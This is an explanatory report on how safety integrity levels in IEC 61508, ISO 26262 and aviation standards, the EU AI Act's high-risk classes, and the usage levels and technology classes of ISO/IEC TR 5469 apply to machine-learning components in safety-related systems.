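| ISO 26262, road vehicles | ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure, controllability | Under 10⁻⁸ per hour, for random hardware faults |
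| Aviation | DAL E to A | Worst effect of the failure | Under 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for a catastrophic failure condition |

Levels in one scheme don't correspond exactly to levels in another. Engineers often compare ASIL D with SIL 3, for example, but the two standards count different faults and assign different methods to their levels.

### A level belongs to a function

Lundteigen stresses that a SIL applies to a specific safety function, not to the system as a whole. A neural network that finds people in images has no integrity level by itself. If it triggers emergency braking, the braking function has an ASIL, and the network must meet the part of that requirement that engineers assign to it. If a museum uses the same network to count visitors, no integrity level applies. The ghost braking example would also be classified differently on a closed test track, where nobody is driving behind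 the car.

Suppliers obscure this when they advertise a "SIL 3 controller". The certificate means engineers may use the controller in functions up to SIL 3, under the conditions in its safety manual. The sensor, the valve and the application program still have to be good enough. The draft scope for the next edition of IEC 61508, on BSI's consultation page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, lets engineers apply the standard to part of a safety function but gives that part no final SIL.

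IEC 61508 grades parts separately, by systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. This grade expresses how confident we can be, given how the part was developed, that its design faults won't make a function at the corresponding SIL fail. The risk classes in AI law, which the next section covers, apply instead to an AI system and its intended use.

### What a higher level adds

For random hardware faults, a higher level means a stricter failure target. Engineers use the failure rates of the parts, the amount of redundancy and the time between tests to calculate whether the design meets the target. They keep checking once the plant is running. If a type of valve sticks more often than expected, the operator can test those valves more often or replace them.

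The failure probability calculation misses most design mistakes. Lundteigen gives this as a reason for using levels rather than a failure probability alone, since a programmer can't work out from a probability how to write or check the software. Each level has tables of recommended methods for doing both.

In a late draft of the software part (IEC, 1997), these tables give each method one of four ratings at each SIL: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation either way, or not recommended. For designing software architecture, formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and verify software, have no recommendation at SIL 1, are recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and are highly recommended at SIL 4. Developers who skip a highly recommended method have to explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

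The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, made a checklist for assessors from the tables in the 2010 edition. From SIL 3 upward, the architecture must include fault detection and diagnosis. At SIL 4, the checklist adds diverse programming, in which developers write several versions of a program and compare their results. The level can also restrict the programming language. In Lundteigen's example, engineers may program an ABB safety controller in a flow-chart language for functions up to SIL 2, but not for SIL 3.

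Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to show that they have met a set of objectives, 71 for level A and 26 for level D. It doesn't assign a failure rate to software.

### The row that advises against artificial intelligence

Many engineers believe that IEC 61508 rules out AI above SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the blog of the chip maker Analog Devices, states that the standard doesn't recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. This reading comes from one row in the standard's table on software architecture. The 1997 draft already had this row, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

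The row's full title is "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The neighbouring rows in the table cover ways of coping with faults while a program runs, such as returning to an earlier state or dropping less important functions. Part 7 of the standard describes the techniques, and the Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), reproduces the text from 2000. In that text, AI supports fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, and "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". Its two references are a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems (programs that apply rules written by people).

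A neural network that detects pedestrians has no rules derived from a specification, and it does the main job instead of repairing faults in other software.

The negative advice also seems to have a narrower reason than distrust of AI. The description refers to a warning elsewhere in Part 7 that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to correct it, since only some errors can be corrected properly. Changing the system's structure while it runs, which involves no AI, has the same "not recommended" entries as the AI row. From SIL 2 upwards, the table recommends a technique with origins in AI, the "safety bag", which is an independent computer that stops the main one from doing anything unsafe. Its only reference in Part 7 is a conference paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

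Under the IEC draft, developers may still use a "not recommended" method if they write down their reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor.

So authors who cite the row as a prohibition on machine learning read too much into it. But the row's description does include forecasting and supervision, so a learned monitor that predicts when a pump will fail comes fairly close to it.

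The narrow reading doesn't help a developer much in practice, either. Lundteigen also concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, but argues from the properties that the standard expects safety software to have, including a correct specification, a fault-free design, simplicity and predictable behaviour. All of these are hard to show for a model that learned from data, and would be even without the AI row. These difficulties are a much better argument than the row, although a table of recommended methods can't support a conclusion as strong as "does not permit".

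### Limits in aviation and on the road

EASA's 2024 guidance excludes items at assurance levels A and B from ML components that use supervised learning. EASA is stricter about unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data without labels, and would initially accept only level D. Equivalent limits apply in air traffic management. Aircraft designers can often lower an item's assurance level if an independent item backs it up, but EASA allows no reduction for items inside an ML component.

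In the guidance, EASA said it set the limits because there was little experience so far and no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives for the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, it singled out the difficulty of bounding how much worse a model performs on new data than on its training data. The cap therefore reflects the evidence available in 2024, and EASA said it would revisit the ban on reductions as experience grew.

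The limits probably still hold, at least in outline. EASA was still describing an initial cap on criticality when it answered the pilots' objections after its first rule proposal. The exact thresholds could change when EASA finalises the revised draft guidance it released for comment in June 2026.

Road vehicles have no comparable cap. Apparently in early 2018, the engineer at Analog Devices found no mention of AI in ISO 26262 and reasoned that carmakers would in theory have to fall back on IEC 61508, even as AI spread through new cars. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by a model's insufficient outputs, by systematic errors and by random hardware faults, so it connects ISO 26262 with ISO 21448. Developers derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, set requirements for the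 data, and build an assurance argument that they maintain after the car is on sale.

ISO/PAS 8800 uses the existing ASIL scale, and the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 still determines the level. Machine learning can in principle be used at any ASIL. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard but which ranks below one. A carmaker that wants to use a neural network in an ASIL D function has a framework for arguing that the function is safe, but no agreed list of methods that would make the argument sufficient.

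### The next edition of IEC 61508

The third edition will deal with AI more directly. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft of the software part, went out for a vote in February 2025. IEC registered the final draft of that part on 1 June 2026, and the final vote on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026), which still listed Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the whole edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

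The new edition sorts AI by technology class, the scale from I to III in TR 5469 that reflects how far known methods can show the required safety properties. In BSI's copy of the draft scope, Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software together with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft excludes class III software, but engineers can still apply SILs to the hardware that runs it.

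The software part is less clear. Its draft scope, also published by BSI, mentions classes II and III in a fragment without a verb, so a reader can't tell whether the part covers them. The final text may well fix this, and it needs to, because some of the most capable models are likely to fall in class III.

IEC describes the change in Part 1 as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. Engineers who want a table of recommended methods for neural networks at each SIL will probably have to look in TS 22440.

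### Does a learned component need an integrity level?

The function has a level whatever technology performs it, so the dispute is about whether that level can guide the development of a learned component. Supporters argue that the driver of the car behind is in the same danger whether a neural network or a hand-written program triggers the ghost braking. They add that exempting learned components would mean the least scrutiny for the part that engineers find hardest to inspect.

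Until the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from relays. Lundteigen lists the objections they raised to replacing relays with programmable controllers. They objected that software was harder to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, that people could change it too easily, and that nobody had agreed on good methods for developing it. All of these objections are now also raised against machine learning. Industry answered them for software with the methods that became IEC 61508 in 1998, and programmable safety controllers are now normal.

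The precedent supports patience more than it supports using the present tables. Most of the methods in the tables depend on engineers reading a program and comparing it with its specification, and with a neural network these methods can fail to show whether it is safe. The code that runs a trained network may be a short, well-structured program in a strongly typed language, with no forbidden constructs. It could satisfy the SIL 3 coding rules even if the millions of learned numbers it multiplies produce dangerous answers. Training software raises a similar problem. The 61508 Association explains that a tool whose output contributes to the running code, such as a compiler, needs evidence that it conforms to its specification. Training software presumably belongs in the same class, but showing that it works as specified doesn't show that the resulting model is any good.

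Testing can't easily make up for this. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, and the trials resemble real use, engineers can claim a failure probability below p with a chance α of being wrong when

n = ln(1/α) / p

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of Part 7 gives two examples in its advice on trusting software with a long operating history. Showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands with 95% confidence takes 300 failure-free runs, and showing fewer than one in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000. For a continuous function at SIL 3, which is limited to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the formula gives 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 machines running day and night would need about four months to accumulate those hours, and the count would arguably have to restart if the model were retrained.

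The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, which is why the standards rely on development methods for software instead of requiring proof by testing. It is also why the lack of accepted methods for learned models matters so much. Developers' current targets are also modest. The 7% miss rate allowed in the simulated braking car would fall in the SIL 1 band if read as a probability of failure on demand. This comparison is rough because the camera gets several chances to see each pedestrian, although successive images of the same person are far from independent.

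The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) takes a middle position. It acknowledges that AI methods differ greatly from those the conventional standards recommend, and calls for developers to use alternative safety arguments that still meet the principles of those standards. This view seems the most defensible. The function keeps its level and its failure target, and the developers of the learned component must produce different but equally strong evidence from the data, training and tests. Some researchers go further and propose a separate "AI-SIL" for the learned component, which a later section covers.

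"Equal strength" is easiest to judge at SIL 1, the lowest level. A SIL 1 function that operates on demand may fail as often as once in ten demands, and a few hundred representative tests can provide useful evidence about that failure rate. There is no agreed equivalent for what a SIL 3 development process is supposed to provide, so a developer who needs SIL 3 today has good reason to put a conventional safety function around the model.

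## When does the law treat an AI system as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a single high-risk class, unlike the several integrity levels that engineers choose from when they analyze a hazard. Whether a system belongs to that class depends largely on what its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it to do. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The Act imposes few duties for most other systems, though it bans some practices outright.

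### Two routes into the class

Article 6 of the Act contains both routes. The first, for products, has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product, or a product itself, under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale. The products covered by these laws include lifts, toys, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

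The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk by this route even though it can't injure anyone. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so "risk" has a broader meaning in the Act than in IEC 61508.

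The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives guidance on both routes. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. They don't appear to be final yet. The consultation ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

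In the draft, the Commission works out a system's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes about it, including instructions, advertising and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the advertising promotes those uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, as sellers of general-purpose models may do, the system can be classed as high-risk by default.

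### What counts as a safety component

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. The second is that its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The provider has a lot of control over the first test because it chooses the intended purpose, but less over the second, which depends on how the product behaves.

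The legal idea of a safety function is looser than the engineering one, which concerns a specific hazardous event. The European Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone and supervising another system that performs a safety function.

One of the Commission's examples is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and slows or stops the robot. The classification goes like this:

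1. Does a listed product law apply? The Machinery Regulation does.
2. Is the system a safety component? Its purpose is to prevent injury, so it passes the first test, and nobody needs to ask what happens if it fails.
3. Does the law require third-party assessment? Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the categories that need special scrutiny, and these include protective devices that detect people.

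The vision system is therefore high-risk. A manufacturer that follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose, may be allowed to assess such a device internally. In the Commission's view, this option lets the manufacturer choose the assessment procedure, but the system is still high-risk.

By contrast, a smart thermostat that learns a household's routine is not a safety component. EU radio equipment law covers it, but its purpose is comfort and lower energy use, and a failure would normally mean a cold room or a larger bill. It meets neither test for a safety component, so there is no need to ask whether it requires third-party assessment.

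An AI system with no safety purpose can still pass the second test. For example, a system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently passes if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. The Commission reasons the same way about software that times lift doors and about lane assistance that a carmaker sells as a comfort feature.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) calls the definition of "safety component", as the Commission interprets it, expansive. The term is much narrower in the part of Annex III on critical infrastructure. There, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. For example, an AI system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, while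 one that only offers insights into traffic flow is not.

### Does a backup change the class?

If a second, conventional device would prevent the accident when the AI failed, an engineer would normally consider the AI less risky. The Commission's chapter on products has no explicit rule on such backups, and its two tests point to different answers on whether the AI is high-risk.

A backup should make no difference under the first test, because the vision system in the robot cell is still there to prevent injury even if a light curtain would also stop the robot. A backup can matter under the second test. The Commission wants more than a theoretical possibility of failure, since the failure must endanger someone "in the product context", and it names system architecture and failure modes as key evidence. If the gas appliance had a separate cut-off that closed the valve whatever the optimiser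 did, its maker could argue that a failed optimiser endangers nobody. The maker would have to show that the cut-off handles every dangerous failure and doesn't share a cause of failure with the AI.

The draft's infrastructure examples come closer to an answer. The European Commission describes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, and McCann FitzGerald reports that it falls outside the high-risk class. The Commission says that the tool doesn't directly control safety functions and that "existing safety systems remain independently operational". Because it gives these facts together, it's unclear whether the independent systems alone would be enough to keep the tool out of the high-risk class. The draft counts detecting maintenance needs as a safety function when neglect could directly compromise the infrastructure, so the tool must be close to qualifying as high-risk.

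On the most natural reading, a backup can keep a supporting tool out of the high-risk class, but a protective tool stays in the class even if it has a backup. This departs from engineering practice, as the hydrogen forecaster described earlier shows. If its maker sells it to warn operators of dangerous gas, the forecaster would probably have a safety function in the legal sense, and the independent shutdown wouldn't change that.

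### Exemptions for particular tasks

On the second route, the law looks at tasks as well as uses. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming job applications by document type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a manager's written appraisal;
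- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher whose marks have suddenly become harsher, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the applicants' files.

In *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the law firm ADVANT Nctm gives these examples from the draft: classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying regulatory references.

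A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work, reliability or finances. A tool that scores each applicant's likely performance therefore can't be exempted as "preparatory", even if a recruiter makes the final choice. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that this rule matters enormously for personnel systems and credit decisions.

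Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document the assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

These exemptions give providers a reason to divide their products. Suppose one program extracts job titles and dates from CVs and another ranks the applicants. The ranking program is high-risk. The extraction program looks procedural, but if it misreads a date, the ranking program may put a good candidate last. The provider can't tell whether the extraction program materially influences the decision by looking at the extraction task alone, because that depends on how its output is used.

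The exemptions don't apply to the product route. McCann FitzGerald points out that they are also of little use for critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a narrow supporting task. The Commission's example of such a system is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre.

### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and delayed its high-risk rules before they took effect. It entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act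 After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension if the standards are late again.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. The two tests were already there, but the Act hadn't explained what a safety function was. The European Parliament and Council thought this could put more systems in the high-risk class than their risks justified, so they added the sentence about intended purpose. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 go with it:

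- Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c excludes products that need third-party assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a technology law tracker, describes this as narrowing the definition and gives August 2028 as the date for the three paragraphs. The narrowing is modest, because the gas optimiser is still a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide, and the Commission's May draft already explained safety functions in nearly the same words as the new definition. The draft quotes the old definition, though, so the Commission will have to update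 the draft.

It is also unclear whether, under the new text, an optimiser that could burn down an empty warehouse without harming anyone is a safety component. The definition covers danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety.

### Machinery that keeps learning

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, which already included cars and aircraft, lawmakers put equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules. The Commission must therefore add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, consistent with the Act's. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

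The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive in January 2027. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", which an outside body must always assess. Part A also includes machines with a built-in self-evolving safety system, but the outside body assesses only that system. For the categories in Part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements.

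The regulation also sets design rules for self-evolving control systems. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

"Self-evolving" most naturally describes a model that keeps changing in use. Developers of safety systems usually train a network and then freeze it, as EASA expects in aviation. If a frozen network isn't self-evolving, the robot-cell vision system belongs in Part B, where the manufacturer may be able to assess it alone. The words "partially" and "machine learning approaches" leave some room for a broader reading that includes frozen networks. That reading would make more sense for safety, since a frozen network is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps changing, but a manufacturer could reasonably argue that lawmakers would have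 written "machine-learned" if they had meant to include frozen networks.

### Classes of medical software

EU medical device law has more than one step on its scale. Devices are in class I, IIa, IIb or III, with III the strictest, and Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation assigns most software to a class:

| Software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| As above, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention | IIb |
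| As above, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose variation could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Other medical software | I |

A program that reads brain scans to guide treatment of acute stroke is in class III, because a wrong decision could kill or permanently harm the patient. Software that controls a device is in the same class as the device. The self-adjusting insulin pump described earlier is in class III under a separate rule for closed-loop systems.

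These classes help determine whether the AI Act treats software as high-risk. Manufacturers must involve an outside body for class IIa and above, so diagnostic AI normally meets both conditions of the product route. Most class I software doesn't, because its manufacturer can declare conformity alone.

Rule 11 classifies software by the worst plausible result of a decision, much as aviation classifies failure conditions. The class doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong or how carefully the doctor checks it. Scan-reading software that advises a specialist is in the same class as software that a busy emergency department follows without question, if both have the same intended purpose.

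### Certainty against accuracy

Companies were worried about unclear classes before the Act was final. For its paper *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in business, used drafts of the law from 2021 and 2022 to classify 106 AI systems from ten company departments. It found 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited. The other 42 were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%.

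appliedAI classified nine of the ten personnel systems as clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems as clearly low-risk, but it couldn't classify seven of the ten accounting and finance systems. It asked, among other things, where a product ends when the AI that predicts its maintenance needs runs elsewhere, and whether a system with redundant protection is still a safety component.

The study's figures are now out of date. appliedAI and its partner companies classified the systems before lawmakers had settled the four exemptions in Article 6(3). No authority checked their classifications, and they left out AI built into specific products. After talking to the EU institutions, appliedAI thought that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. The study is still good evidence that a list of uses isn't automatically clear, and some of the questions it raised, including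 the one about redundancy, have only partial answers three years later.

Critics' other complaint is that a class based on use can miss the risk. Under the infrastructure rules, an AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk only if national authorities have designated the operator as a critical entity. The same sensor at an undesignated utility is outside that part of the list, although a burst main would be just as dangerous to people nearby. Patrol robots in heating plants are also outside it if they can detect problems but not intervene, even though detecting dangerous situations is the first item in the Commission's list of safety functions. Two detectors with the same use also get the same class, even if one misses one person in ten and the other misses one in a million.

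Supporters of classes by use reply that a provider needs to know its duties before it collects training data, when nobody knows how often the model will fail. The provider also makes the first judgement itself and saves money if the risk comes out low, so a list that it can't easily dispute has some value. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the list.

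The failure test for safety components comes closest to measuring real danger, but it is the hardest part of Article 6 to apply because the result depends on each product's architecture. The test seems worth this uncertainty because, without it, the maker of the gas appliance could avoid the high-risk class by calling its optimiser an efficiency feature. The rule about critical entities is harder to defend on safety grounds, though it gives each operator a definite answer.

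## How is an AI component classified by its place in a safety system?

A neural network that stops a robot arm when someone steps into its cell needs much stronger safety evidence than one that plans the arm's next job, even if engineers trained both in the same way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes such cases by combining usage levels with technology classes. The usage levels, mentioned earlier, describe how closely AI is tied to a safety function. The technology classes describe how far known methods can show the required safety properties.

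TR 5469 calls the scheme an example, and nobody has to follow it. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that a technical report contains no requirements, but that courts and other outsiders may still treat it as the profession's view of how things should be.

### Usage levels

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-related system and can make the function's decisions automatically | A vision model stops a robot arm when it detects a person |
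| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but cannot make those decisions automatically | A model diagnoses faults in the stop function's sensors and reports them to technicians |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a function that decides automatically | A coding assistant writes the program that decides when to shut down a reactor |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a function that cannot decide automatically | The assistant writes a self-test that only reports faults |
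| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often reactor pressure rises far enough to trigger the shutdown |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A scheduling model shares a computer with the emergency stop but runs in a sealed-off part of it |

The general ideas behind the A2, C and D examples come from TR 5469, and the other examples follow from its definitions. The split between A1 and A2 works like a very coarse automation level, and it can understate the importance of a diagnostic model. If the stop function relies on that model to find an otherwise hidden fault, a missed fault could leave the arm running. Under TR 5469, the evaluation may change in such a case.

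Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable. The vision model in the robot cell is at A1 if the cell relies on it, but it could be at C if a light curtain already provides all the protection the cell needs. As the previous section explained, EU law would probably treat the model as a safety component in both cases.

### Technology classes

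Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For class II technology, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III technology, engineers can't identify such requirements and methods.

Engineers choose the required properties for each application, so the same type of network can be in different classes. A small network with two inputs might be in class II because engineers can test it densely over its whole input range. A network of the same type that reads camera images might be in class III.

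The class also depends on where a model's parameters come from. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a model is in class I if engineers set its parameters by hand and review them in the usual way. A learned model can also be in class I if engineers analyse and verify its parameters after training. They may also extract new engineering knowledge from the parameters, validate it and use it to build the next system. The parameters of most neural networks are too complex for any of this.

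The coding assistant at B1 is harder to classify. Nobody could verify the parameters of a large language model, so the assistant is probably in class III, but engineers can review the program it writes as they would any other. The scheme doesn't specify whether a full review makes up for using a tool that nobody can verify. EASA's position on AI tools, described earlier, is that it can, provided people check the output completely and independently.

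### From the questions to a result

TR 5469 has a flowchart for the classification. The definitions lead to these questions:

1. Does the AI work inside the safety-related system? If so, it is at A1 if it can make the function's decisions automatically, and otherwise at A2.
2. If not, did engineers use it to develop that system? If so, it is at B1 or B2, depending on whether the resulting function decides automatically.
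3. If neither applies, can it still affect the safety function indirectly? If so, it is at C, and otherwise at D.
4. At every level except D, can engineers develop and review it using existing standards? If so, it is in class I.
5. If not, can they identify additional methods that provide the missing properties? If so, it is in class II, and otherwise in class III.

The level and the class together give the result:

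| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus an appropriate set of additional requirements | No suitable methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Developers can hardly use class III above level D because they have no known way to reduce the risk enough, although the entry isn't a formal ban.

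The table has the same row for every level except D. Engineers work out the additional requirements for class II at each level, so these can differ, but the table doesn't list them. A class III model at level C has no accepted route even though its failure may not be critical, while the same model at D needs nothing beyond the existing standards. Level D also allows a model to keep learning in use, whereas the other five restrict learning to development. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that their model belongs at D.

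### One component, several classes

The pedestrian detector in the simulated braking car is a trained network, but it also needs a lot of ordinary software and a chip to run on. Egawa and Mariani show these parts in five layers:

- the application graph, which describes how the processing steps connect, and the machine-learning framework;
- the trained model and the compiler that translates it for the hardware;
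- libraries of calculations, such as matrix multiplication;
- the executable machine code and its compiler;
- the computing hardware.

Engineers can review a C++ library for matrix multiplication under IEC 61508, so the library is in class I. The deep learning model that uses it is more likely to be in class II or III. TR 5469 recommends the usual safety properties for the lower layers and special ones for the upper layers, but includes every layer in the safety assessment.

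This saves work, because the developer needs new kinds of evidence only for the upper layers. It also limits what a certificate for an AI chip or library can prove, because even correct multiplication gives wrong results if training produced the wrong weights. The whole component probably belongs in the class of its least verifiable layer, since an error in any layer can reach the output.

### The three-stage realization principle

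TR 5469 has a procedure, called the three-stage realization principle, for technology that existing standards don't fully cover. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. Training is part of the second stage, and the finished model runs in the product in the third.

Within each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, identify the topics relevant to each, select methods to address those topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. Egawa and Mariani use verifiability as an example of a property. To decide how to assess a network's performance and when to stop verifying, engineers have to define what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs to evaluate. The acceptance criteria can apply to pixels, images, sequences of images or whole data sets.

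The requirements for the braking car show why the choice matters. The network may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which could still allow it to miss one person in every image. A separate requirement for sequences of five consecutive images makes a long run of misses unacceptable.

Finally, engineers need an overall argument, such as an assurance case, that the criteria satisfy a general rule on acceptable risk. The rule might require that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable, or that a new system be at least as good overall as the existing one. This is the hardest step, because the procedure has no formula for converting a 7% miss rate into an accident rate. Two teams could also choose different properties at the start and both follow the procedure correctly.

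Ladkin objects that TR 5469's description of an AI system doesn't fit adaptive control. His examples include a NASA project in which an MD-11 airliner flew using only differences in engine thrust. A neural network that kept learning during the flight translated the pilots' normal control inputs into thrust commands. In the passage Ladkin quotes, an AI system consists of a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. The MD-11's network instead sent commands to the engines, and the aircraft's response became part of its next input.

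Ladkin seems to have quoted a draft. The same passage in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes a model whose parameters contain its knowledge, which fits a neural controller better. The other half of his objection still holds because, according to a note in TR 5469, the report's three-stage diagram leaves out feedback loops, including those in systems that change the real-world situation. Developers of a learned controller would have to add properties for these loops, and a controller that learns in flight would also conflict with the restriction on learning above level D.

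### A forecaster for hydrogen leaks

The most detailed test of the classification is the hydrogen forecaster introduced earlier, which Flehmig and colleagues place at level D. It covers leaks in the enclosed space around a ship's tank connections. A conventional simulation of a single leak takes hours, while the forecaster takes seconds. It uses two models in sequence.

The leak-rate model averages the estimates of seven small neural networks. It uses readings from 29 sensors during the ten seconds after any of them first detects more than 0.9% hydrogen, and the system keeps the resulting estimate for the rest of the leak. The dispersion model uses the estimated rate to predict the hydrogen concentration at a given time and position, even where there is no sensor. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values with each prediction.

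The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of gas released in a channel 5.8 metres long, not from a ship. On leaks that were not in the models' training data, the leak-rate model's error averaged 0.052 grams per second, compared with an average leak of 0.35 in the data. The dispersion model's error was 1.76 percentage points of hydrogen when Flehmig and colleagues gave it the true leak rate, and 2.49 points when it had to use the estimated rate, as it would on a ship.

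Flehmig and colleagues consider this increase acceptable and note that the sensors themselves are accurate only to within one percentage point. However, hydrogen in air becomes flammable at 4%, so an average error of 2.49 points is more than half the distance between clean air and a flammable mixture. The test leaks often reached much higher concentrations, so the error near 4% may be smaller. The 95% uncertainty ranges were cautious, since they contained 99% of the measurements, but they were 12.8 points wide on average. An operator who sees a low forecast with a range that wide can't rule out a flammable concentration.

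The errors were worst for the largest leaks. The leak-rate model severely underestimated leaks above one gram per second, where there was little training data. The dispersion model then predicts too little hydrogen, so the forecast understates the danger most for the most dangerous leaks.

The independent emergency shutdown guards against this because it runs on conventional logic and acts at the flammability limit regardless of the forecast. The forecaster can only recommend earlier steps, such as reducing the flow or switching on ventilation. The design also includes a rule-based check on incoming data and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but Flehmig and colleagues have not yet developed either in detail.

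They argue that level D applies because the shutdown is the safety function, it meets its integrity level without the AI, and the AI can't interfere with it. They say this lets established risk reduction measures apply and lowers the barrier to using AI.

### Does advice belong at level C or level D?

TR 5469 puts a tool that helps a human supervisor by simulating the outcomes of different decisions at "C or D". The hydrogen forecaster does something close to this, so TR 5469 doesn't settle how to classify the forecaster.

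The case for D depends on a narrow reading of its definition, which requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function. On that reading, a bad forecast has no impact because it doesn't make a valve close more slowly. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly says that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a person can always override them. But it also calls for a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even if the result is that no SIL is needed.

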